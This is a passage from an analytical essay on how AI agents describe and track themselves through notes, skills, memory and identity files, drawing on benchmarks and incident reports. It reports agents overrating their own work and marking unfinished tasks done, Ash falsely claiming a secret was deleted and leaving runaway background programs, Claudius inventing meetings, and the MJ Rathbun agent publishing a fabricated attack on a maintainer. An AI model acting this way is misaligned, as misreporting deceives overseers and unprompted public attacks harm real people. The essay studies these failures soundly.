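Repeated summarising makes such losses worse. Osmani describes a goal being summarised again and again until the agent does something nobody asked for. If each rewriting preserved 95% of the details, and every detail were equally likely to be lost, only about 36% would survive 20 rewritings. In practice, an agent will presumably keep the main purpose and drop the exceptions, which are often what a later session can't work out for itself.

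Keeping the original text on disk as a backup may help less than one would expect. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Wang (2026) compared ways of shortening an agent's history across four models. When the scaffold let the models recover the text it had removed, they rarely did so, and their accuracy didn't improve. A model has little reason to look for the removed text if nothing is obviously missing from the summary.

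### When the author is also the judge

A progress file can also be wrong about what it includes. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, reports that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. This tendency was strongest in design, where no test can determine quality, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

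Rajasekaran therefore gave the judging to a separate agent. For website design, this evaluator received four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and examples of scored work. It opened the page in a browser, took screenshots and wrote a critique, which the other agent used to improve the design. For larger applications, the two agents first agreed in writing on what would count as done. One agreement, for a program that lets users make video games, listed 27 criteria for a single stage. If the result fell below the threshold on any criterion, the stage failed.

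Even in a separate role, the evaluator was too lenient at first, because it was also a language model and tended to be generous to other models' work. In early runs it found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. He still found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

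In a comparison using Opus 4.5, a single agent built a game maker in which the game didn't respond to the controls. The full scaffold's version had a playable game, but cost more than 20 times as much. This is one example, and the full scaffold also had a planning agent that expanded the request, so we can't tell how much the evaluator contributed. The evidence that agents praise their own work is also limited, since it comes from an engineer who didn't report how often it happens, but it is consistent with the experiments in which models overestimated their chances of success.

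If agents judge their work generously, a task marked "done" in a progress file may not be done. Suppose the retailer's agent copies 100 tables and gets 80 right. It marks all 80 good copies as done, and also half of the 20 bad ones. The file then lists 90 tables as done, and one in nine of those entries is false. Monday's session had the error messages and odd results in its context window, and might have reconsidered. Tuesday's session sees only the word "done" beside all 90 tables, so it can't tell from the file which entries were doubtful.

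The agent can reduce this problem by recording how it reached a conclusion. "Row counts matched at 16:40; names not checked" gives the next session something to act on, whereas it would have to take "table copied successfully" on trust. Better still, a program can write the entry after running the test. Claude Code's goals feature takes a similar approach. VentureBeat reports that it separates the agent that does the work from the one that decides whether the work is finished. Anthropic advises users of the feature to name a measurable end state, say how the agent should prove it has been reached, and list anything that must not change along the way.

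However, an evaluator can only judge what it can inspect. To check the promise to the accountant, it would probably do best to read the conversation in which the agent made that promise.

### SkillsBench: instructions written by people and by models

In engineers' reports, the effect of the notes' quality is hard to separate from the effects of the rest of the scaffold. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison. It studies skills, which are folders of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or examples. A skill for analysing flood risk, for example, might name the standard statistical method and the commands that carry it out. Skills mostly describe how to do a job, so they aren't full self-descriptions. But the experiment works like a handover, because one session writes the text and a new session with none of its context has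 to use it.

The benchmark has 87 tasks, each scored by a fixed test. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, human-curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. For three combinations, the researchers also had the model write the skills. A first session received the task and Anthropic's own guide to writing skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with only the resulting files.

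| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the model | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents therefore did worse with their own instructions than with none. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined a few runs, most of them chosen because their results differed greatly between conditions.

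The second session often didn't use the files. In 10 of the 12 runs examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent didn't open or even mention them. In Claude Code, writing the files could interfere with the task itself. In one run, the first session correctly converted a 3D model to another file format, as the task required. But it had been instructed not to solve the task, so it saved the result in a temporary folder, and it was still writing the skill when the run ended.

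Some of the files also presented mistakes as facts. In one task, the model had to find the mass of a scanned object. It guessed that the measurements were in millimetres, but wrote this in its skill as a "critical gotcha" without marking it as a guess, and included a script that converted them. Both later runs used the script without checking it and gave an answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the model's guess was more defensible than its score suggests.

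### How far does the comparison carry over?

The evidence that self-written skills did harm is weaker than the evidence that they didn't help. An unopened file should leave the score roughly where it was, so it can explain a lack of benefit but not a fall of 11 points. Missing runs don't explain the fall either, because even if all of them had succeeded, scores would have risen by only about one point for Claude Code and Codex and three for Gemini CLI. In an earlier round of the benchmark, described in *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average across seven combinations. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the set of tasks has changed since the early versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

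The curated skills also had some advantages. Li and colleagues chose them from the top quarter for quality, and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The scaffolds listed the curated skills for the agent in their usual way, whereas the self-written files often went unnoticed. *SkillsBench* therefore compares good human instructions that were properly presented with model instructions that sometimes barely reached the agent. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that even curated skills help less when agents have to find and choose them themselves.

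An even bigger difference from an agent's own notes is that the first session had to write about a job it hadn't done. The retailer's agent writes on Monday evening after a day of copying tables, so it has results to report. The clearest success for self-written skills came from a case more like the retailer's, where the task was to stop parts of a web page from jumping around. The first session had inspected the page, and its skill named the faulty components and the order in which to fix them. Claude Code passed with this skill and failed with the curated one.

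Li and colleagues count this success as leakage, because a skill is supposed to teach how to do a type of task and this one amounted to an answer key. This is right for a benchmark of reusable skills. But a handover note should be full of details about one job, so as a handover note, what the model wrote was very good.

In the experiments with curated skills, tasks with short or medium-length instructions gained about 20 points, while those with the longest gained only 0.7. This is weak evidence against long notes, because the longest group had only five tasks and differed from the others in more than length. It is consistent with the warning about loading too many notes.

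### Notes that grow with experience

An agent can also write general lessons after each task and use them in the next. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), a method published in 2025, keeps these lessons in a "playbook" in the agent's prompt. When a model repeatedly rewrites all its notes, each version tends to be shorter and vaguer, and a single rewrite can erase most of what the agent has learned. To avoid this, ACE has the model add or edit separate entries and leave the rest of the playbook unchanged.

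This protects old lessons but can let the playbook grow without limit. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) studied ACE in a setting where the agent attempted each task only once, as it often would in real work. The agent therefore couldn't retry a task until a lesson proved correct.

Hu first tested whether the part of the system that writes the playbook could itself improve with experience. In two versions, this writer kept a record from one task to the next, which was in effect a set of notes on how to write notes. In one of them, the writer had also practised beforehand with retries. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, neither version reliably beat the comparable system without such a record. With a smaller model, the writer with a record produced a much larger playbook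 and the agent did worse.

AppWorld suits this kind of learning because its tasks are related and use the same apps repeatedly, so a lesson about how one app lists its contacts will probably be useful again. ACE's playbook helps agents there, but when Hu tried it on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tasks, he found no consistent improvement over agents that learned nothing as they went. The retailer's migration is more like AppWorld, since table 72 resembles table 71. An agent that handles a different office job every day would benefit less from lessons learned on earlier jobs.

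Hu examined 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed, to find out what an agent could have learned from its failures. All 74 had some problem with the benchmark itself, and Hu found good evidence that the agent had also done something wrong in only 35 of them. Hu chose these tasks for their high failure rate, so they don't show how common faulty tasks are overall.

They do show how easily an agent could write something false about itself. In 39 of the 74 cases, a note beginning "I failed because I..." would have lacked good support. Suppose the retailer's old server drops the connection during a large copy. The agent might record "I can't copy tables over two gigabytes". In every later session, it would then avoid a job it could do, and so it wouldn't discover the mistake. Osmani describes a related danger, in which an agent learns a shortcut from a few unusual cases and then applies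 it everywhere.

An agent's notes on its own competence therefore have to explain its successes and failures as well as record them. The agent, a person or another system has to work out the causes, which is harder than writing a summary. After the failed copy, the agent could at least try again with a smaller table and on another day before concluding that the fault was its own.

### Are newer models better at it?

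Anthropic's memory experiments suggest that an agent can write adequate notes for its later self. In one, a model answered questions about a database and could learn from its mistakes. According to 杨, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down guesses it hadn't tested. Opus 5 was the first model to fully check a suspected rule before saving it, and its notes contained verified rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps. The later Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained significantly from having a memory.

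The contrast was greater in the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which a player explores a map and wins badges by beating opponents. Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle, object and character. After 10,000 steps it had won one badge and was spending much of its effort searching its 413 memory files, many of which were out of date. Fable 5 saved only strategies, plans and rules it had checked. It kept nine files and won four badges. Opus 5.5, which kept its notes short and up to date, finished the game.

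These results don't show how much the notes themselves helped, because Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 are much stronger models than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have played better with any notes, or none. A fairer test would give one model's notes to another and measure how far it got. The database experiment is better evidence about the notes, since a verified rule is better than an untested guess whichever model reads it. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the experiments, also cautions that the benefit of memory depended on the model and its instructions, and that the tests differ too much to combine into one ranking.

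Better models may need less help deciding what to save. In the same experiments, letting the model judge what was important worked better than giving it a fixed rule, and requiring it to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory. Better models also seem to need less outside checking. When Rajasekaran moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for many tasks that the model now handled reliably, but the evaluator still found faults in work near the limit of the model's ability. A long migration full of unfamiliar tables will probably include some work near that limit, whichever model does it.

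Even a strong model can't fully predict what will matter later when it writes notes, so some of Anthropic's improvement comes from having the notes revised afterward. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called dreaming, in which a model reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns such as repeated mistakes, and revises the notes. By then, the model can see which facts were useful in later sessions.

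Yang gives an example from *Pokémon Red*, in which Claude had written down the wrong location for a building. Because it trusted the note, it kept falling into the same traps and walking in circles. During dreaming, it compared the note with the log of the original session and corrected the error, and it later got through that part of the game. The correction was possible because the scaffold had kept the log. If the retailer also keeps the original messages, a review on Monday night could recover the promise to the accountant, even if the agent left it out of its handover.

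## What happens when an agent's identity file misleads it or is rewritten?

The wrong note in *Pokémon Red* misled the agent about one building. A wrong description of who the agent is could do wider damage, because the scaffold loads it into every session and it can affect any decision. OpenClaw keeps this description mainly in the personality file, SOUL.md. The file may be misleading from the start, or it may become misleading later, since agents can usually edit it themselves.

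### Thirteen agents on one social network

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of an agent's identity file, SOUL.md, with that of other settings. The researchers ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents post and people watch. A scheduler started about 400 sessions for each agent. One agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model, and four had extra operating rules in AGENTS.md.

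The four personalities were a cryptic Oracle, a thorough Explainer, a Contrarian, and a Mirror that adapts to whoever it talks to. The extra rules varied how freely an agent could post and whether it kept memory files.

| What differed | Words per message | Contrast phrases per 100 sentences | Question marks per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 8 |
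| Personality file | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 0 to 23.4 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 0 to 2.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 5.0 to 18.6 | 4 to 11 |

The Explainer wrote 28 times as many words per message as the Oracle. The ratio was 2.3 between the wordiest and tersest models, and 1.4 between the agents with different rules. The Contrarian used the most contrast phrases, which include ordinary words like "but" and "however" as well as "I disagree".

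However, the personality files prescribed much of this. The Oracle's file contained the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and a ban on questions, while the Explainer's contained an instruction to use headers or numbered steps in long answers. The agents may just have been following style instructions. The rules files were mostly about when to post, so they were less likely to change message length. Two of them did include instructions to keep replies short, but those agents averaged 84 and 93 words, about the same as the default agent.

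The scheduler's message also gave extra weight to the file under test. At every session, the personality agents got a reminder to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", and the rules agents got a similar pointer to AGENTS.md. The agents in the model group got no such reminder. With only one agent per condition, the results also don't show how much two identical agents would have differed by chance.

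In Wilson and colleagues' study, the default agent joined eight communities, while the four agents with the same files but other models joined between one and six. Either the model or the missing reminder seems to have mattered, although the researchers conclude that the choice of model had little effect. Agents without memory did not always join more communities than those with it. One cautious agent without memory joined eleven and its counterpart with memory joined four, which is why the researchers suggest that having no memory makes an agent explore more. But of the two agents with more freedom, the one without memory joined five and the one with memory joined eight.

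The experiment is fairly good evidence that a personality file can change how an agent writes. It didn't test whether such a file changes what an agent is willing to do to someone, which is what people wanted to know about an incident three months earlier.

### The rejected contribution

Shambaugh, the target of the hit piece, tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster. According to Willison (2026), the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission because the project requires a human contributor who can show that they understand the code. In a second post, also in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*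 (2026), he explains that he wrote up the task to help new programmers learn. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post about him. It had looked through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, put his decision down to insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised and carried on submitting code to other projects.

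All of that happened in public. Shambaugh also obtained the account's activity data, which showed it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack was posted eight hours into that period. The regular activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but it can't show whether a person had asked for the post.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. In a statement Shambaugh quotes, the operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. Its instructions were to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me".

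The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. In one sentence of the statement, the operator actually wrote that they *did* tell the agent what to say, but the surrounding sentences suggest they left out a "not". The operator is anonymous, so the statement is hard to check.

### Who wrote the file?

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. The agent had posted the same text, except for the last several lines. It is only partly clear where each line came from.

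| Line in the published file | Evidence about who wrote it |
|---|---|
| "This file is yours to evolve" | OpenClaw's default text |
| "Have strong opinions" | The default has "Have opinions"; it isn't known who added "strong" |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The spelling mistake suggests a person |
| "Champion Free Speech" | A misspelling in the text below it suggests a person, but the operator doesn't know when the line appeared or changed |
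| "Don't stand down" | The operator doesn't know when this appeared or changed either |

Only the default text's author is known for certain. Shambaugh thinks many of the other lines look like AI writing, and that the operator probably wrote some and the agent added or edited others. The agent was also unsure, writing of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." An agent that starts each session from its files can't tell who wrote them without a record of who did.

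Lines missing from the file may matter as much as lines somebody added. Wilson and colleagues reprint OpenClaw's default SOUL.md from a version two months later. It contains instructions for the agent to be careful with anything public, to remember that it is a guest in someone's life, and to ask before acting externally if in doubt. The published file contains none of these. If the February default had the same lines, the operator or the agent removed them.

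### How much did the file do?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, although he gives detailed reasons. The agent produced long posts faster than a person could have, apologised afterwards and attacked nobody else. But there are no logs of what the operator sent, the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and the published file could be made up.

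Even if the agent acted alone, I think it would be premature to blame the file, because a single run can't show whether the file or something else led to the post.

Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent whose file has lines such as "call things out" would write the attack. But the same file contains "Don't be an asshole", which the agent didn't follow, and anyone who knows the outcome can pick out the lines that fit it. Before the file came out, Shambaugh had given an equally plausible explanation of how OpenClaw's mild default lines about being helpful, opinionated and resourceful could lead to the attack. If both files explain the attack about equally well, the attack is weak evidence about which lines mattered.

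Factors other than the identity file could also have contributed to the post. The operator had told the agent to blog about its dealings with other projects and to respond without asking. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, and it isn't clear which model wrote the post. To find out what the file contributed, somebody would have to run the same agent many times with and without the disputed lines.

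### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

MJ Rathbun also seemed to confuse itself with whoever had deployed it. In a comment that Shambaugh calls confused, it wrote that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)" had deployed it and given it guidance, although both names were its own. A year earlier, an agent at Anthropic made a bigger mistake about itself, even though its prompt contained the correct information.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The prompt included the words "You are a digital agent" and a statement that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for the agent. It also called the agent the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a home office.

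On 31 March 2025, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything, it tried to email Anthropic's security team.

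Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a person. This false story about itself helped it return to normal behaviour.

Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or why it ended. Some of the set-up was misleading, since Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack. The line about being a digital agent may also have had little effect because the role, the address and the long conversation all suited a human shopkeeper, but that is a guess. The case shows that a true statement in the prompt may not stop an agent from acting as if it were false.

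For a second phase later in 2025, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It added better tools for tracking customers and stock, required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and introduced a second agent as manager. The shop lost money much less often. The manager was less successful, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Because the model, tools and procedures all changed, we can't tell from the second phase which change, if any, would have prevented the first phase's confusion.

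### What the agents reported and what they had done

Shapira and colleagues saw smaller errors of this kind in the *Agents of Chaos* study. An agent named Flux mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Another agent, Ash, correctly worked out what was happening but did nothing about it, and Flux took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. Like Perry looking in the supermarket mirror, Flux was observing itself without realising it.

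Ash made mistakes about its own abilities. A researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it reset the email software on its own machine, then reported that the secret was gone. Ash had removed only its own access to email, and its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The next day Ash published an account of the episode in which it claimed that "Nuclear options work". If a later session relied on that account, it would believe it had an ability it never had.

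In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and announced that the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, but it left the first two running.

Ash also announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times during an argument, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed here, because Ash had no way to mute a conversation. In the same argument, Ash told a researcher that its record of people's names was gone. It had removed the names from its files, but they were still in its context window.

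Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a model of whom they served and whom they might affect, a private place to deliberate, and a self-model. They explain the missing self-model using a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task, and one at level 3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. They judge that their agents were taking actions suited to level 4 with the understanding of level 2.

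This diagnosis fits the endless background programs. It is less convincing for the argument, where a mute button would have helped, or for the email, where Ash may have misunderstood how email works rather than anything about itself. Ash could also sometimes judge when to stop. In an earlier trial, it watched its files for about three minutes, found that they had stopped changing, and finished. The researchers were looking for failures and didn't try to measure how common they were. Both Ash and Flux ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from early 2026.

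Better self-descriptions would have fixed only some of these problems. Ash could have learned from its prompt that it couldn't mute a channel, but it had to check the mailbox to learn that this particular deletion had failed, because the prompt was written beforehand.

### Locks, histories and drift checks

The agents in that study could edit every file in their workspace, including their own instructions, and outsiders sometimes got them to make harmful changes. One possible remedy is to make the identity file read-only, as Wilson and colleagues did for all thirteen of their agents, with the MJ Rathbun case in mind. Their experiment doesn't show that the lock kept behaviour stable, because they had no agent with an editable file for comparison and reported averages for the week instead of changes over time.

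A lock also preserves whatever is already in the file, so if MJ Rathbun's operator wrote the combative lines, locking the file would have kept them. And an agent can describe itself elsewhere. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md includes an instruction for the agent to update that file, among others, when it learns a lesson, so the agent could add a new description of itself there while SOUL.md stayed the same.

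The default SOUL.md includes a request that the agent tell the user if it changes the file. MJ Rathbun's copy still had this request, but the agent's operator couldn't say when two of the most important lines had appeared. A saved history of the file would have shown when they were added, without relying on the agent to report its edits or the operator to remember them. Shapira and colleagues charted the edits to Ash's files over time. A history lets the owner find and undo a bad edit, though it doesn't prevent one.

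Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes checking the agent's behaviour as well as its files. He defines an agent's identity as the probability of each response to each input, and considers it still the same agent if these probabilities have changed by less than some threshold. The owner would ask the agent a fixed set of questions, convert the answers into a short code called a hash, and count the positions where it differs from an earlier hash. Too many differences would mean the agent had drifted.

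As described, this check can't distinguish a small drift from a large one if it uses an ordinary cryptographic hash, because changing one letter of the answers changes about half of the code. It would need a code that stays similar when the answers are similar, and a threshold that allows for models often answering the same question differently from one run to the next. Menon has built the parts of his system that store identity and memory in separate files, but the identity-checking file exists only as a concept, and he acknowledges that the framework still needs testing.

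A drift check compares an agent with its own past, so even a working one would find nothing wrong with an agent whose file had been combative from the first day. It might also miss an agent that nearly always behaved normally but published one attack.

If the scaffold held every public post until a person approved it, that would cover both cases, whatever the identity file contained. But the owner would have to be willing to read the posts, and MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask.

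## Can training replace the written description?

An agent can edit its identity file, and other people can persuade it to make bad edits, but neither can change the model's weights. If training could put an accurate self-description in the weights, that description would be safe from such edits, take up no room in the context window and be present in every session, but it would also be much harder to correct.

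### What could the weights hold?

Whether training can supply a fact depends largely on when the fact became true. Training could in principle teach the furniture retailer's agent to be wary of tables full of names, or to compare row counts after every copy.

An agent cannot have learned in training that an administrator withdrew the restore command this morning, that $190 of the budget is left, or that Monday's session copied 71 tables. It has to read such facts in its input or discover them by acting, which can be risky. To find out whether it still has the restore command, the agent might have to run it, which could overwrite a table.

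Training can still affect how an agent uses facts that change. Lamb and colleagues trained agents that learned to spend according to their budget, although the scaffold had to supply the budget each time. Training can therefore work alongside a written description, and a developer can ask which parts of a prompt a better-trained model no longer needs.

### Anthropic deletes most of a prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

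| Text in the old prompt | What replaced it | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against long comments and unrequested planning documents | A line telling the model to match the surrounding code, and the model's own judgement | Instruction |
| Examples of how to use each tool | Tools whose settings make their use clearer | Instruction |
| Detailed guidance on reviewing and checking code | Skills that the agent loads when it needs them | Instruction, moved elsewhere |
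| Passages about tools that repeated the tool descriptions | The tool descriptions alone | Partly self-description, still in the input |

Judging by these examples, nearly all of the deleted text was instruction. The only self-description in them was about the agent's tools, and it was a duplicate. The remaining text is mostly information that training can't supply. Anthropic says a system prompt should specify which product Claude is operating in and what it is doing there. The same weights run in many products, so they can't encode which one the model is in now.

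Some of the old instructions did rest on facts about the agent. Anthropic gave earlier models lines such as "default to writing no comments" because, without that rule, many of their comments were wrong. The line didn't mention this weakness, and when a newer model no longer had it, the line became a restriction that sometimes conflicted with what the user wanted.

The figure of 80% overstates how much text the agent can do without, since some of the guidance moved into skills. It also doesn't show how much of the old prompt was useful. Anthropic found requests in which the system prompt, skills and user gave conflicting advice about comments, so some of the deleted lines may have hindered older models too. Anthropic would have to publish the effect of the same deletion on an older model to separate the effect of better training from that of removing a bad prompt. Coding evaluations are also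 a poor test of rules meant to prevent rare disasters. For example, Anthropic originally wanted strong guidance to stop Claude deleting files. If a rule prevents one such accident in 10,000 sessions, a few hundred test tasks probably won't show the effect of removing it.

Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran makes the same point about whole scaffolds in his post on harness design. He argues that every component encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own, and that the assumption may be wrong or go out of date. When he first tried cutting his scaffold back radically, the result was worse than the original, and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time.

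With Opus 4.6, he found he could drop the rule that split the work into separate stages. He kept the planning agent, because without it the main agent started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. He would have missed this difference if he had kept or removed both together. These are one engineer's judgements of a small number of builds, so they are better evidence for testing each part separately than for removing any particular part.

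### Does added text pay for itself?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test of the opposite change, adding text. Over 60,000 public software projects include a context file such as AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents an overview of the project and instructions for working on it. The researchers measured whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features.

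The study used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no context files. It also introduced a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had supplied context files. Each agent worked without a context file, with a model-generated one, and, on the new benchmark, with the developers' own. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two sizes of GPT-5 model, and Qwen Code with a small open model.

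| Comparison with no context file | Change in success rate | *p*-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written, new benchmark | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Human-written, new benchmark | +2.4 points | 0.21 | About +19% |

None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant, though the human-written files did significantly better than the model-written ones (*p* = 0.038). With 552 runs per condition on the new benchmark, a real gain of two or three points could easily go undetected, but the rise in cost is much clearer.

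The agents used the files. When a file mentioned a package manager called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But the overviews didn't help them reach the code that needed changing any sooner. The smaller GPT-5 model even searched for the context file and reread it, although the scaffold had already put it in the context window.

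These files describe repositories far more than agents, so the study is direct evidence about the drawbacks of adding text but only indirect evidence about self-knowledge. In the study, instructions changed behaviour but descriptions had little effect, and MIRROR found the same with models' own scores. The study also suggests that some descriptions don't help because the agent would soon find out the same information itself. An overview of a code repository mostly repeats what an agent can learn by listing the files, whereas a line about its remaining budget does not.

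### Training an agent to predict its own failure

An agent's knowledge of its own competence is the most promising kind of self-knowledge to train, since competence changes slowly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state at every step how likely it was that its whole attempt would succeed. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away.

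During training, the agent attempted each chore six times. Suppose it stated a confidence *c* at some step, and let *Y* be 1 if that attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The step then earned

1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

This is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, turned into a reward. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average by saying 20% and 0.75 by saying 50%, so honesty pays. The agent also earned a reward for completing the chore. Hathidara tested four variants of the confidence reward, with small additions that affected how the estimates spread out or how much successes counted.

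Such an agent can look more perceptive than it is if it simply lowers its estimate at every step. Failed attempts at these chores tend to run longer than successful ones, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. Hathidara therefore compared the agent with a baseline that followed this rule, using only the step's position. The scores below measure discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

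| Steps and comparison | Agent before training | Agent after training, four variants | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| First three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.50 |
| First step only | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 | 0.50 |
| First three steps, attempts at the same chore | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 | About 0.50 |

Over all steps, counting steps was a better guide to failure than the trained agent's confidence. But the step count is no use at the start of a run, so the improvement there reflects something the agent learned, which was to tell which *chores* it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same chore, training made no detectable difference. If this carried over to the retailer, the agent might learn to flag the invoices as risky before starting, but it wouldn't get better at noticing that today's copy was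 going worse than yesterday's.

In TextWorld, a different set of text games, the trained agent did get better at telling in the first few steps which of its attempts would succeed. But an agent trained only to report its confidence in the right format reached a similar score, so the gain may not have come from the Brier reward.

Calibration improved much more than discrimination. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, as the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always answered "6%" would have had almost no gap. Hathidara acknowledges that the agent was largely learning how often it fails. A developer could state that in one sentence, although nobody tested whether doing so would have lowered this model's stated confidence.

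A sentence giving an overall success rate couldn't have helped the agent rank the chores. Training did help, mainly by letting it rank them sooner. The untrained agent gave almost every chore about a 50% chance of success at its first step, but could sort them fairly well once it had seen some results. If it attempted only the half of the chores it was most confident about in the first three steps, its success rate would rise from 20% to 36%, and the trained agents would do no better. The remaining benefit of training is an earlier warning, which matters most when the first few steps are expensive or hard to undo.

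### Training an agent to ask for a note

Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, connected an agent's self-assessment to an action. Their method, KnowSelf, teaches an agent when to consult a store of written rules. They took chores with a known correct action at every step and had the untrained agent propose its own. If the agent was right, they left the example unchanged. If it was wrong but corrected itself on a second try, they inserted a reflection marker. If it was wrong twice, they inserted a knowledge marker and a suitable rule. After training on these examples, the agent produces the markers itself, and when it produces a knowledge marker, the scaffold adds a rule to its context.

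In ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B trained in this way completed 84.3% of chores and consulted the rules at 15% of its steps. Two other trained agents, which received knowledge at every step, completed 75.4% and 77.6%. A smaller model, Gemma 2B, consulted the rules at 26% of its steps and completed 79.9%. When Qiao and colleagues gave their own agents a rule at every step, the agents did worse than when they decided when to consult one. So the written rules were more useful once the agent had learned when it needed them.

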